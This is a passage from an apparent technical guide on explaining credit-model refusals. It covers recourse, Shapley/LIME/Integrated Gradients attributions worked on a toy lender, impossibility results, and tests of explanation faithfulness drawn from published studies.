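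Kothari and colleagues tested three types of model on three public credit data sets, using only constraints that apply to everyone. Between 0.2 and 31.3 per cent of refused applicants had no recourse. They used these results to check two popular programs. For boosted trees on the HELOC data, DiCE recommended an impossible change to 42.1 per cent of refused applicants and found nothing for another 21.1 per cent who had recourse. For logistic regression, AR, the integer-programming method by Ustun and colleagues, recommended an impossible change to 41.1 per cent of refused applicants. Both programs can enforce simple rules, such as keeping an input fixed, but not rules that link several inputs.

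A finding that recourse exists means only that the change is possible in principle, and the applicant may not be able to make it in practice. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to flag harmful models rather than to certify safe ones. The proof that no recourse exists also requires inputs with a limited number of values and changes with predictable side effects.

### Do the reasons in refusal letters help?

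Lenders in the United States must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and many report the inputs with the highest attribution scores. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested how often applicants could reverse a refusal by acting on those reasons.

They define an input's responsiveness score as the share of possible changes to that input, including any side effects, that lead to approval:

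*μ*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*) = P( *f*(*x* + *a*) = approval | *a* is a possible change to input *j* ).

In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor could instead have two loans, one or none. The model would approve two of those options, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1, while age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. For applicant 1 of the three-input lender, the payment record scores 1. For applicant 2, who needs two changes at once, every input scores 0. So if every input scores 0, either there is no recourse or it takes a combination of changes.

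Cheon and colleagues used the same three data sets as Kothari and colleagues and wrote explanations naming the four inputs with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. LIME scores come from a simple model fitted near one case. The table shows how often changing just one of the named inputs could have reversed the refusal.

| Data set and model | Refused applicants whom one change could help | SHAP named such an input | LIME named such an input |
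|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| HELOC, boosted trees | 25.3% | 17.7% | 6.8% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| German credit, boosted trees | 68.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 76.0% | 56.7% | 58.2% |

For logistic regression on HELOC, 77.3 per cent of the SHAP explanations identified no input that could reverse the refusal if changed alone. Not all of these were failures of SHAP, because 36.8 per cent of refused applicants needed several changes and 22.2 per cent had no recourse. Among applicants whom one change could help, SHAP identified such an input for just over half. Leaving out inputs that nobody can change raised the overall share of explanations that identified one only from 22.7 to 29.7 per cent.

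The two studies report matching figures for logistic regression and random forests on HELOC, but not for boosted trees. With boosted trees, Kothari and colleagues found that 22.3 per cent of refused applicants had no recourse, while Cheon and colleagues found 53.1 per cent. A lender should therefore test its own model instead of relying on published figures for that type of model.

Attribution scores measure how much each input contributed to a decision, not whether a person could change the outcome (recourse), and theorists have proved that the two aims can conflict. Someone who wants to know what counted against them may also be better served by hearing about an input they can't change. Choosing reasons by responsiveness offers recourse only to applicants whom a single change could help. With logistic regression on HELOC, the other 59 per cent would get no reasons, and a lender in the United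 States could not leave them without any. The responsiveness score also gives every possible change equal weight, so an unrealistically wide range for income can make income look more useful than it is.

Naming a useful input may not be enough if the letter doesn't say how much to change it and in which direction. In a further test with boosted trees, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99 per cent of their available credit. The model would approve this applicant at 66 per cent but not at 55 per cent. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 and, if only income changed, would have to earn at least 581 less to be approved. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would reward lower earnings, and a lender might well catch this before using the model. Fewer than 7 per cent of the SHAP and LIME explanations in that test named even one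 input that could reverse the refusal when changed alone in the expected direction, without a larger change bringing the refusal back.

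## Using feature attribution

A lender uses feature attribution when it lists the inputs with the highest SHAP scores in its refusal letters. An analyst can calculate every score correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, so it helps to do the calculation once by hand.

### Shapley values for one applicant

The three-input lender refuses applicant 1, who has late payments, steady income and high debt. We count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and assume that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. The lender's approval rate is then 0.375, which is what someone who knows nothing about the applicant would expect. The Shapley values divide the difference between the actual decision and this rate, −0.375, among the three inputs.

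Let *v*(*S*) be the average decision for applicants who have the same values as applicant 1 for the inputs in *S*. With *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

*φ*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. Three inputs have only six orders, so we can list them.

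| Order in which the inputs are revealed | Payment record | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| record, income, debt | −0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| record, debt, income | −0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| income, record, debt | −0.5 | +0.125 | 0 |
| income, debt, record | −0.5 | +0.125 | 0 |
| debt, record, income | −0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |
| debt, income, record | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.125 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −0.417 | +0.083 | −0.042 |

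In the last order, learning that debt is high lowers the expected approval rate from 0.375 to 0.25. Learning that income is steady then raises it to 0.5, and learning about the late payments lowers it to 0. The changes in each row add up to −0.375, so the averages do too.

### Scores for inputs that made no difference

Debt has a score of −0.042, yet it did not affect this refusal. The only minimal sufficient reason is late payments, and the smallest change that reverses the decision is a clean record. Debt never affects the decision for anyone with steady income. If the lender's letter listed every input with a negative score, applicant 1 would read that high debt counted against them, and could pay it all off and still be refused.

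Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, base their criticism on cases like this. They call an input irrelevant to a decision if it appears in no minimal sufficient reason. For applicant 1 the distortion is small, because debt's score is a tenth of the payment record's. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a worse case, a decision tree with four inputs whose only irrelevant input gets the largest score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

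A defender can reply that Shapley values give 0 to an input that never changes a decision. Debt isn't such an input, because it determines the outcome for applicants with a clean record and unsteady income.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers two further objections: that other definitions of the Shapley value exist, and that the counterexamples are a restricted set rather than complex practical models. It answers the second by pointing to the large number of counterexamples. This shows that scores can mislead for a great many functions, but not how often they do in models trained on loan records.

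Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the average over orders but replacing *v*, so that an input scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. One way to do this is to set *v*(*S*) to 1 if *S* is a sufficient reason and to 0 otherwise. For applicant 1, the payment record then scores 1 and the other inputs score 0. For applicant 2, who has late payments, unsteady income and high debt, the record scores 0.67 and the others 0.17 each, which reflects the second sufficient reason. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper from database research, also treats scores built from minimal reasons as a viable repair.

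The repair makes the scores harder to compute, because the analyst has to find out which sets of features are sufficient. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that, unless P = NP, no score that respects relevance can be computed in polynomial time for a family of logic circuits that includes binary decision trees. Ordinary Shapley values are fast to compute for the same circuits.

### LIME and Integrated Gradients

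LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of a case, queries the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results. Each feature's score is its coefficient in the linear model. The scores depend on how much the copies differ from the original, which the analyst chooses.

Integrated Gradients needs a model with gradients, such as a neural network. The analyst chooses a baseline, the reference inputs against which the method compares the case, and moves in a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the case *x*. The score for input *i* is

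(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>′) × the average of ∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub> along the line.

The scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). The lender's yes-or-no rule has no gradient, so the last two rows below use a smooth version, *r*(*i* + *d* − *id*). In this version, each input ranges from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Scores for applicant 1 | Payment record | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
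| Shapley values | −0.417 | +0.083 | −0.042 |
| LIME, changing each input in half the copies | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| LIME, changing each input in 5 per cent of copies | −0.95 | +0.05 | −0.003 |
| Integrated Gradients, worst possible applicant as baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, best possible applicant as baseline | −1 | 0 | 0 |

All five rows are correct by their own definitions. LIME comes close to what the applicant needs to know when it is fitted close to them. The worst-applicant baseline gives 0 for every feature because applicant 1 scores no better than that baseline, so there is no difference to divide among the features.

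Attribution methods also disagree on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that LIME takes more computation than versions of SHAP written for particular kinds of model, and that it gave less stable results than SHAP in a test on synthetic data.

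### Estimation error

With many inputs, analysts cannot list every order for most kinds of model, so they sample. Each sample uses a random order and a random person whose details stand in for the inputs not yet revealed. The analyst records how much the decision changes when input *i* is revealed, then averages these changes to estimate the input's Shapley value.

The earlier formula for sampled guarantees, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, applies here too. Each recorded change lies between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as for a yes-or-no result, so a margin *m* and a probability of failure *q* require four times as many samples:

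2 ln(2/*q*) / *m*².

For a margin of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 74,000 samples per input. A margin of 0.05 needs about 3,000. The analyst can reuse each order for all the inputs by replacing the stand-in person's details one at a time. For a model with 20 inputs, this takes 21 queries per order. A margin of 0.01 therefore needs about 1.5 million queries, which take 26 minutes at a thousand queries a second.

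The bound allows for changes that vary as much as possible, but they usually vary less. For applicant 1, most samples show no change. With the actual variance, an analyst needs about 9,300 samples for the payment record, 2,900 for income and 1,500 for debt to get the same margin, which is between an eighth and a fiftieth of the general bound. An analyst who doesn't know the variance can estimate it from the first few thousand samples. For an ensemble that adds up its trees' scores, TreeSHAP avoids sampling.

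Analysts who rely on default settings may do much worse. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP program's estimates with exact Shapley values for models small enough to compute them. The values essentially never matched, and the rankings almost never did. Some of the mismatch may come from different definitions, since the exact values were calculated as if every combination of inputs were equally common, whereas SHAP bases its estimates on the background data it receives.

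More samples would bring the estimate for applicant 1's debt closer to −0.042, but the letter would still mislead.

### What a score shows about nearby changes

People often read a positive score for income as a sign that a higher income would raise the output, and a score of 0 as a sign that income doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither inference is safe for any method with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have:

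- Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose two lenders score applicants on income only. Both give 0.5 to someone who earns £30,000, and both give 0.3 on average across the population. By completeness, income's attribution is +0.2 in both cases. Between £27,000 and £33,000, the first lender's score could rise with income while the second's falls. The applicant needs to know which lender they are dealing with, but can't work this out from the attribution.

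The proof generalises this to any model behaviour near the applicant and any target attribution. The attribution is the model's output at the applicant's income minus its average output, so changing the scores of people far from the applicant can shift the average until the attribution equals the target. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the applicant and have the same attribution, or behave identically there and have different attributions.

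Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of tests. A test is any rule that takes the attributions and decides between two descriptions of the model, such as "the output rises with income here" and "it falls". Its specificity is its worst-case probability of being right when the first description is true, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. For every possible test,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

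Tossing a coin achieves 50 per cent on both measures, while always answering "rises" achieves 100 per cent on one and 0 on the other. No way of reading the attributions guarantees a better combination than these guesses.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes some values further away. It also assumes that the kind of model is flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with a few straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are. Tree ensembles produce steps rather than sloping lines, but the same adjustment of the average should still work.

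SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, but the theorem shows that satisfying them guarantees nothing about how the model behaves near the applicant. Sarpong and Commey therefore aren't quite right to summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

### Tests on trained networks

A guarantee that fails for some model might still hold for most models in use. Bilodeau and colleagues first examined a very simple family of models, *ax*<sup>*n*</sup> − *x* with *a* drawn at random. Under their conditions on the baseline, the attribution and the slope at the chosen point had different signs between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

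They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets. Five were tables, including one of credit approvals, and three were collections of images. For 20 cases per network, they changed one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded how the output changed. They checked whether attributions could predict if raising the input was better than lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all.

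SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, though not reliably. On images, no method clearly beat guessing. The results for Integrated Gradients also depended on the choice of baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to choose the right one in advance without knowing the data and the model in detail.

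The first failure is partly due to the experiment's rule for interpreting the scores, under which a positive attribution means "raise this input", as in some published applications. In a linear model, an input's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. If higher income helps, someone with a below-average income therefore gets a negative score for income, even though raising it would help them. The rule would fail about half the time even for a linear model. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every way of interpreting the scores.

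### Querying the model instead

Once the analyst knows what the applicant wants to find out, a few direct queries may answer it better. Suppose the question is whether changing one input by up to 5 per cent can move the output by 1 per cent or more. If the output can't change faster than the input, random queries within that range detect such an effect with probability

1 − 0.6<sup>*n*</sup>

after *n* queries, according to Bilodeau and colleagues' formula. Five queries give a 92 per cent chance of detecting it, and there are no false alarms, because the test only reports an effect it has observed.

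For ten inputs that may change together, the same level of assurance takes roughly 20,000 queries, and this number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. By comparison, each SHAP explanation in the experiments on tables averaged over 500 sets of inputs and 100 background records, which can take 50,000 runs of the model. The formula doesn't cover models whose output jumps, such as tree ensembles, because the jump can occur in an interval too narrow for random queries to hit.

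The theorem doesn't apply to some models. In a linear model, anyone who knows a feature's average can recover its weight exactly by dividing the attribution by the person's distance from that average, unless the person is exactly average. Gradients also correctly describe the effect of sufficiently small changes in any differentiable model. Models whose inputs take only two or three values fall outside the theorem's assumptions, although applicant 1's score for debt shows that attributions can mislead there too. The theorem does apply to flexible additive models, since the two-lender example needs only one input, but the owner of such a model can show the applicant the curve for income.

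### Recourse that changes abruptly

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no attribution method can guarantee both that it shows people how to reverse a decision and that it gives nearly identical people nearly identical advice. It seems fair to expect the second of any method meant to do the first.

"Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust" defines an attribution as recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that would achieve a person's goal whenever such a change exists. An attribution is robust if small changes in a person's inputs never make it jump. In the paper's simplest example, a model takes one input *x* and outputs *x*². Suppose each person can move *x* by up to 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1. People above 0.75 can only succeed by increasing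 *x*, so their attribution must be positive, while people below −0.75 can only succeed by decreasing *x*, so theirs must be negative. An attribution that changes smoothly from negative to positive must be 0 for someone in between. That person could succeed by moving either way, but an attribution of 0 gives them no direction, so it is not recourse sensitive.

The same thing happens to counterfactual explanations, because the difference between a person and their nearest counterfactual is also a list of numbers, one per input. For example, a lender might approve anyone whose income is above one threshold or whose debt is below another. A rejected applicant slightly closer to the income threshold would be told to earn more, while an almost identical applicant slightly closer to the debt threshold would be told to borrow less.

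Neither of those applicants has been misled, which is why Fokkema and colleagues prioritize recourse over robustness. They suggest giving people a set of options instead of one. Both applicants would then see "earn more or borrow less", and their explanations would differ little.

Linear models avoid the conflict when the aim is approval. So does any continuous model whose approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that every point on the line between two approved applicants is also approved. Each refused applicant then has a single nearest counterfactual, which moves smoothly as their inputs change. The approved region for the lender with two thresholds is not convex, because someone halfway between a high earner with high debt and a low earner with low debt may miss both thresholds.

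### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Retraining a model can also change the explanation without changing the decisions. Suppose every applicant in a lender's records has either a steady income and low debt or an unsteady income and high debt. A model that uses only income and a model that uses only debt will then make the same decision about every applicant on record, but the explanation will attribute the first model's decisions entirely to income and the second's entirely to debt.

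In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a general version, which they have checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. If training can produce models that rank two inputs in opposite orders of overall importance, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across retraining, and put every pair of inputs in order. This is because a faithful ranking has to follow each model, so it has to change when the models disagree.

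In their survey of 77 public data sets, 68 per cent had unstable attributions, which they consider a low estimate. Their credit example uses two inputs, annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which they say typically have a correlation of 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. If the model is retrained 20 times, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the rest. For an idealised form of gradient boosting, they also prove that when two correlated inputs are equally useful, the one the first tree happens to pick gets 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times the attribution of the other, where *ρ* is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8, it gets 2.8 times as much.

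Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which brought the rate of reversals below 1 per cent. They also recommend reporting a tie when inputs can't be separated. The average describes what such models tend to rely on, but if the lender uses only one of them, the average may not describe the model that refused the applicant.

Changing the type of model can also change the feature rankings, even when the predictions stay the same. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP rankings for pairs of models that made identical predictions. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons across 24 data sets, the rank correlation was below 0.5. In one illustration, boosted trees and logistic regression both rate a defendant as high risk, but the main driver is prior convictions (38 per cent) for the boosted trees and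 age (42 per cent) for the logistic regression.

The paper attributes the gap to interactions. A tree model's score for education can depend on experience, which isn't possible in a linear model. If the outcome depends on the two together, the gap between trees and linear models remains however much data the analyst collects. It disappears only if the true relationship is additive or both types of model can represent the same functions. Some disagreement is also expected because "identical predictions" here means identical yes-or-no answers, and two models can give the same answers with quite different scores.

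Thackshanaramana also argues that tree models that agree on enough data have the same SHAP values, which seems to conflict with Caraker and colleagues' results on retrained trees. Correlation between features can explain the difference. Two tree models may agree on every realistic applicant but disagree about combinations that rarely or never occur, such as steady income with high debt in the example above, and interventional SHAP evaluates the models on those combinations.

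A lender with one fixed model can still truthfully report that model's SHAP scores. But the lender would be wrong to conclude from them that income matters more than debt for repayment, when a different random seed would have supported the opposite conclusion.

### Evidence that a decision was wrong

An applicant may want to contest a refusal instead of changing their circumstances, and an odd-looking attribution can seem like good grounds. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examine how well such an attribution supports a challenge in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. For example, LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan would raise the applicant's estimated chance of repaying, when the applicant reasonably believes that it should lower it.

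Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if the applicant is right, it follows only that the model's probability is wrong for some case near theirs, and only if LIME's linear model fits well enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variance the loan amount contributes to its output. The applicant's own probability might be correct, or it might be wrong without affecting the outcome. For example, if the model puts the chance of repayment at 0.40 and the lender requires 0.60, correcting the figure to 0.42 still leads to a refusal. Most models have errors somewhere, so the lender has little reason to reverse its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues consider even a counterfactual version of Shapley values inadequate here, because it relies heavily on predictions for people far from the applicant.

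They identify three kinds of evidence that do justify a reversal by the lender's own standards. One is disagreement among models that the lender had no good reason to choose between. Suppose the lender retrains its model 20 times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 12 models refuse the applicant while eight approve. The outcome then depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. Whichever decision is right, at least eight of the 20 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of error. That doesn't mean this refusal has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, because the eight approvals may be the errors.

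The applicant's data may also contain an error. If applicant 1's late payments belong to someone else with the same name, querying the model once with a clean record shows that the lender would have approved the loan. The lender can hardly dispute that result without questioning its own model. To make this check, applicants need to see the data held about them and try corrected values on the model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend allowing both.

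The third is relevant evidence that was not among the model's inputs. A student whom a program flags for cheating can produce dated drafts and handwritten notes. The program's result may be correct given its inputs, but an attribution only divides the result among those inputs, so it cannot account for the drafts or notes.

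## Testing how accurate an explanation is

A firm that sends explanations to thousands of people needs to know how often they are wrong. An analyst can compare each explanation with the exact one if the model is small, but for a large model the exact explanation is usually unavailable, so analysts rely on indirect tests. Each test checks something narrower than whether the explanation is right, and an explanation can pass one test and fail another.

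### Fidelity on fresh inputs

Some explanations, such as LIME's linear model or the rule "a clean record secures approval", predict what the model will do in similar cases. To test one, the analyst can draw new inputs near the case, run the model on them, and count how often the explanation predicts the model's decision. The inputs have to be new because LIME fits its linear model to altered copies of the case, and the fit usually looks better on those copies than on new inputs.

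Passing the test shows that the explanation predicts the model's decisions well for inputs like those sampled. This can mislead if nearly all the sampled inputs get the same decision. If the model refuses 97 per cent of applicants near the case, a rule that predicts refusal for everyone has a fidelity of 97 per cent but does not explain why anyone was refused. The analyst should report that rule's fidelity next to the explanation's.

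High fidelity also doesn't show that the model uses the inputs named in the explanation. If income and debt always go together among real applicants, a rule based on debt can correctly predict every decision of a model that uses only income.

### Deletion tests

An attribution doesn't directly predict any decisions, so analysts usually test it by removing inputs. They replace the inputs with the highest scores by neutral values, such as averages, and measure how far the output moves. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three measures from this family:

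- Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score for its decision falls when the analyst removes the named inputs. A large fall is good.
- Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the analyst keeps only the named inputs. A small fall is good.
- Infidelity is the average of [Σ *φ*<sub>*i*</sub>*h*<sub>*i*</sub> − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *h*))]² over random changes *h*, where *φ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the attribution for input *i*. A small value is good.

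They show that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also disagree about a single explanation, as the three-input lender shows. Applicant 2 has late payments, unsteady income and high debt. Suppose an explanation names only the late payments, and the analyst replaces removed inputs with the best possible values. The lender still refuses when only the late payments remain, so the explanation scores perfectly on sufficiency. The lender also refuses when only the late payments are removed, because of the unsteady income and high debt, so the explanation gets the worst possible score on comprehensiveness. Both scores are correct, because the late payments were enough for the refusal but not necessary.

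Infidelity treats each attribution as a slope, so it can rate a correct SHAP score as inaccurate. If a linear model adds two points per £1,000 of income, someone who earns £3,000 less than average has a SHAP score of −6 for income. Lowering their income by another £1,000 reduces the model's output by two points, but by the infidelity formula, it should rise by six. Shanklin and colleagues therefore recommend identifying what the explanation claims, then choosing comparisons that test that claim. If a letter says late payments were enough for a refusal, for example, the appropriate check is a sufficiency test.

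The result also depends on the replacement values. Applicant 1 has late payments, steady income and high debt. Replacing the late payments with a clean record turns the refusal into an approval, but replacing them with the worst possible value changes nothing, because late payments are already the worst value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the choice of replacement heavily affects both the results and the ranking of attribution methods. For this reason, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) runs its deletion tests on images with two kinds of replacement.

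An explanation method can also score well because it works the same way as the test. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 32 data sets. One was feature ablation, which replaces each input with its average and records how much the output changes. The table gives the range of average results across ten bands of model accuracy, for cases that every model classified correctly.

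| Method | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| SHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

The first two columns show results from deletion tests. The faithfulness estimate compares attributions with the effects of replacing inputs. Feature ablation calculates almost the same thing, so its near-perfect results on this test are little evidence of its accuracy. Selectivity, which removes inputs in order of importance, gives the three methods similar scores.

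A firm shouldn't rely on accuracy results from someone else's data, because they can vary between datasets. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP failed a faithfulness check 6 per cent of the time on house prices and 26 per cent of the time on wine quality, where the inputs were correlated. The figures for LIME were 6 and 20 per cent.

### Repeat runs and small input changes

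SHAP and LIME usually rely on random samples, so an analyst can test whether an explanation is stable by repeating it with a different random seed. With 100 samples per input, estimates of applicant 1's Shapley value for debt, which is exactly −0.042, would mostly fall between −0.08 and 0. Close agreement between runs shows that the sample is large enough for a stable result, but not that the result is useful, since debt made no difference to that refusal. If the program reuses its random seed, the runs will match whatever the sample size, so the test can't show whether the explanation is stable.

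The analyst can also change the case slightly and see how much the explanation changes, as shown in the last column of the table. Stability doesn't establish accuracy, since a method that gave everyone identical scores would be perfectly stable. LIME was generally the most stable method but did worst on the faithfulness estimate. Some of SHAP's instability may be sampling noise, because Pereira and colleagues used only 200 samples per explanation, although one data set had 1,776 inputs. Running SHAP repeatedly on the unchanged case would show how much of the instability is noise.

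Average sensitivity can hide rare jumps in an explanation. In one group of results, feature ablation had an average sensitivity of 0.27, but the largest recorded change was 72.6. Fokkema and colleagues proved that a method that always offers recourse must sometimes jump, so a jump isn't always an error.

### Agreement between methods

Many analysts run several methods and trust an explanation more if the methods agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order and the sign of their scores. Nearly all thought the scores themselves were not comparable between methods.

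Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common. Three stricter versions also require the shared inputs to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a set of inputs that the user selects. The researchers then applied six explanation methods to data on criminal defendants, German credit applicants, news articles and photographs.

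For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, which had 20 inputs instead of seven. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90, when both scored whole regions instead of single pixels.

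In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. When SHAP was one of the options, they chose it two thirds of the time.

Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong, because the methods measure different things. Agreement between similar methods is only weak evidence that the explanations are accurate. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, consistently agreed in these tests, but they share most of their calculation, so they would share many of its faults.

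### FinRegLab's tests on credit models

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested tools that lenders might use. FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, ran the study with researchers at Stanford. They trained models on American credit records from 2009 to 2017 and selected 3,000 applicants whose estimated risk of default was above 10 per cent, the study's cut-off for refusal. Tools from five companies and four open-source tools each identified four inputs as the drivers of each refusal.

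In the first test, the researchers looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for those four inputs and checked whether the model approved that person. If the four inputs explain the refusal, the model should rarely approve such an applicant. In the second test, they improved the original applicant's values for the four inputs and checked whether the model then approved that applicant. For comparison, they ran both tests on four randomly chosen inputs.

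| How the tool chose four inputs | Similar applicant approved: complex models | Similar applicant approved: logistic regression | Approved after the change: complex models | Approved after the change: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest scores towards refusal | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

On complex models, the four SHAP tools in the first row did far better than chance, and LIME did only slightly better than chance. On logistic regression, SHAP did better in the first test and LIME did better in the second, so the choice of test affects which tool looks more accurate even on this simpler model.

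LIME's poor results may be partly due to how the tools used it. Two of the three LIME tools ranked inputs by the size of their scores and ignored the sign, so they could name a fact in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. For two SHAP tools that did the same, between 15 and 24 per cent of similar applicants were approved. A lender can fix the ranking without changing methods.

The two tests can also give different results when inputs are correlated. If a model uses only income but an explanation names debt, and the two always go together, applicants with similar debt will also be refused, so the explanation will pass the first test. It will fail the second, because changing debt alone will have no effect. Consistent with this, Blattner and colleagues found that changing only the named inputs had modest effects. Even with the best tool, changing those inputs reversed only 15 per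 cent of refusals by complex models, which used hundreds of inputs.

The researchers also measured agreement between tools. For complex models, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, while two LIME tools shared 0.3. Grouping similar inputs raised these figures to 2.3 and 1.5. But broad groups can make agreement look better than it is. For logistic regression, agreement between LIME tools rose from 1.1 to 3.6 when the researchers sorted the inputs by type of loan into only four groups.

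Nobody knew which inputs had actually determined the model's decisions, so Blattner and colleagues could compare each tool with other tools and with chance but couldn't measure how often it was right. They tested the inputs that the tools named, not the wording of refusal letters, which often combine several inputs into one reason.

### Trials with a known answer

A researcher can measure accuracy directly by creating data from a known formula, training a model on it and comparing the attributions with the formula. Katakam (2026) did this in *AGOP-IxG* for three tasks with 20 inputs each, of which only five or six affected the outcome. The table shows the share of total attribution that each method gave to the irrelevant inputs. Spreading attribution evenly across all 20 inputs would give the irrelevant ones 70 to 75 per cent.

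| Method | Linear task | Curved task | Task with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method | 6.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| SHAP | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| LIME | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% |

LIME was competitive on the linear task but came last on the other two. It also did worse on FinRegLab's complex models than on logistic regression. Testing a method on a simple model therefore doesn't show that it will work on a complex one.

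These percentages may overstate the errors. The formula describes how the data arose, but the network learned its own rule. It fitted its training data perfectly, including random errors in the labels, so it may have used some irrelevant inputs. An attribution that gives those inputs a score could be right about the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) mentions the same criticism of tests against a fixed answer. Katakam also defined the right answer for the curved and interaction tasks as each input multiplied by its gradient, which resembles AGOP-IxG more than it resembles SHAP.

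For real data, Katakam used a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It replaces the inputs that a method ranks highest with their averages, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy drops. On 30,000 credit card records, the five methods' results ranged only from 0.374 to 0.383, which is too close to tell which method is best. ROAR also tests how useful inputs are to a new model rather than to the original. If income and debt carry the same information, removing income barely reduces accuracy, even if the original model relied only on income.

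The 2026 paper *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* describes a test that avoids some of these problems. The test removes the most important input from a data set, such as the loan amount in German credit records, and retrains the model without it. An explanation that still names the loan amount must be wrong, because the retrained model never receives it. An explanation that passes this test can still be wrong in other ways.

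### An acceptance test

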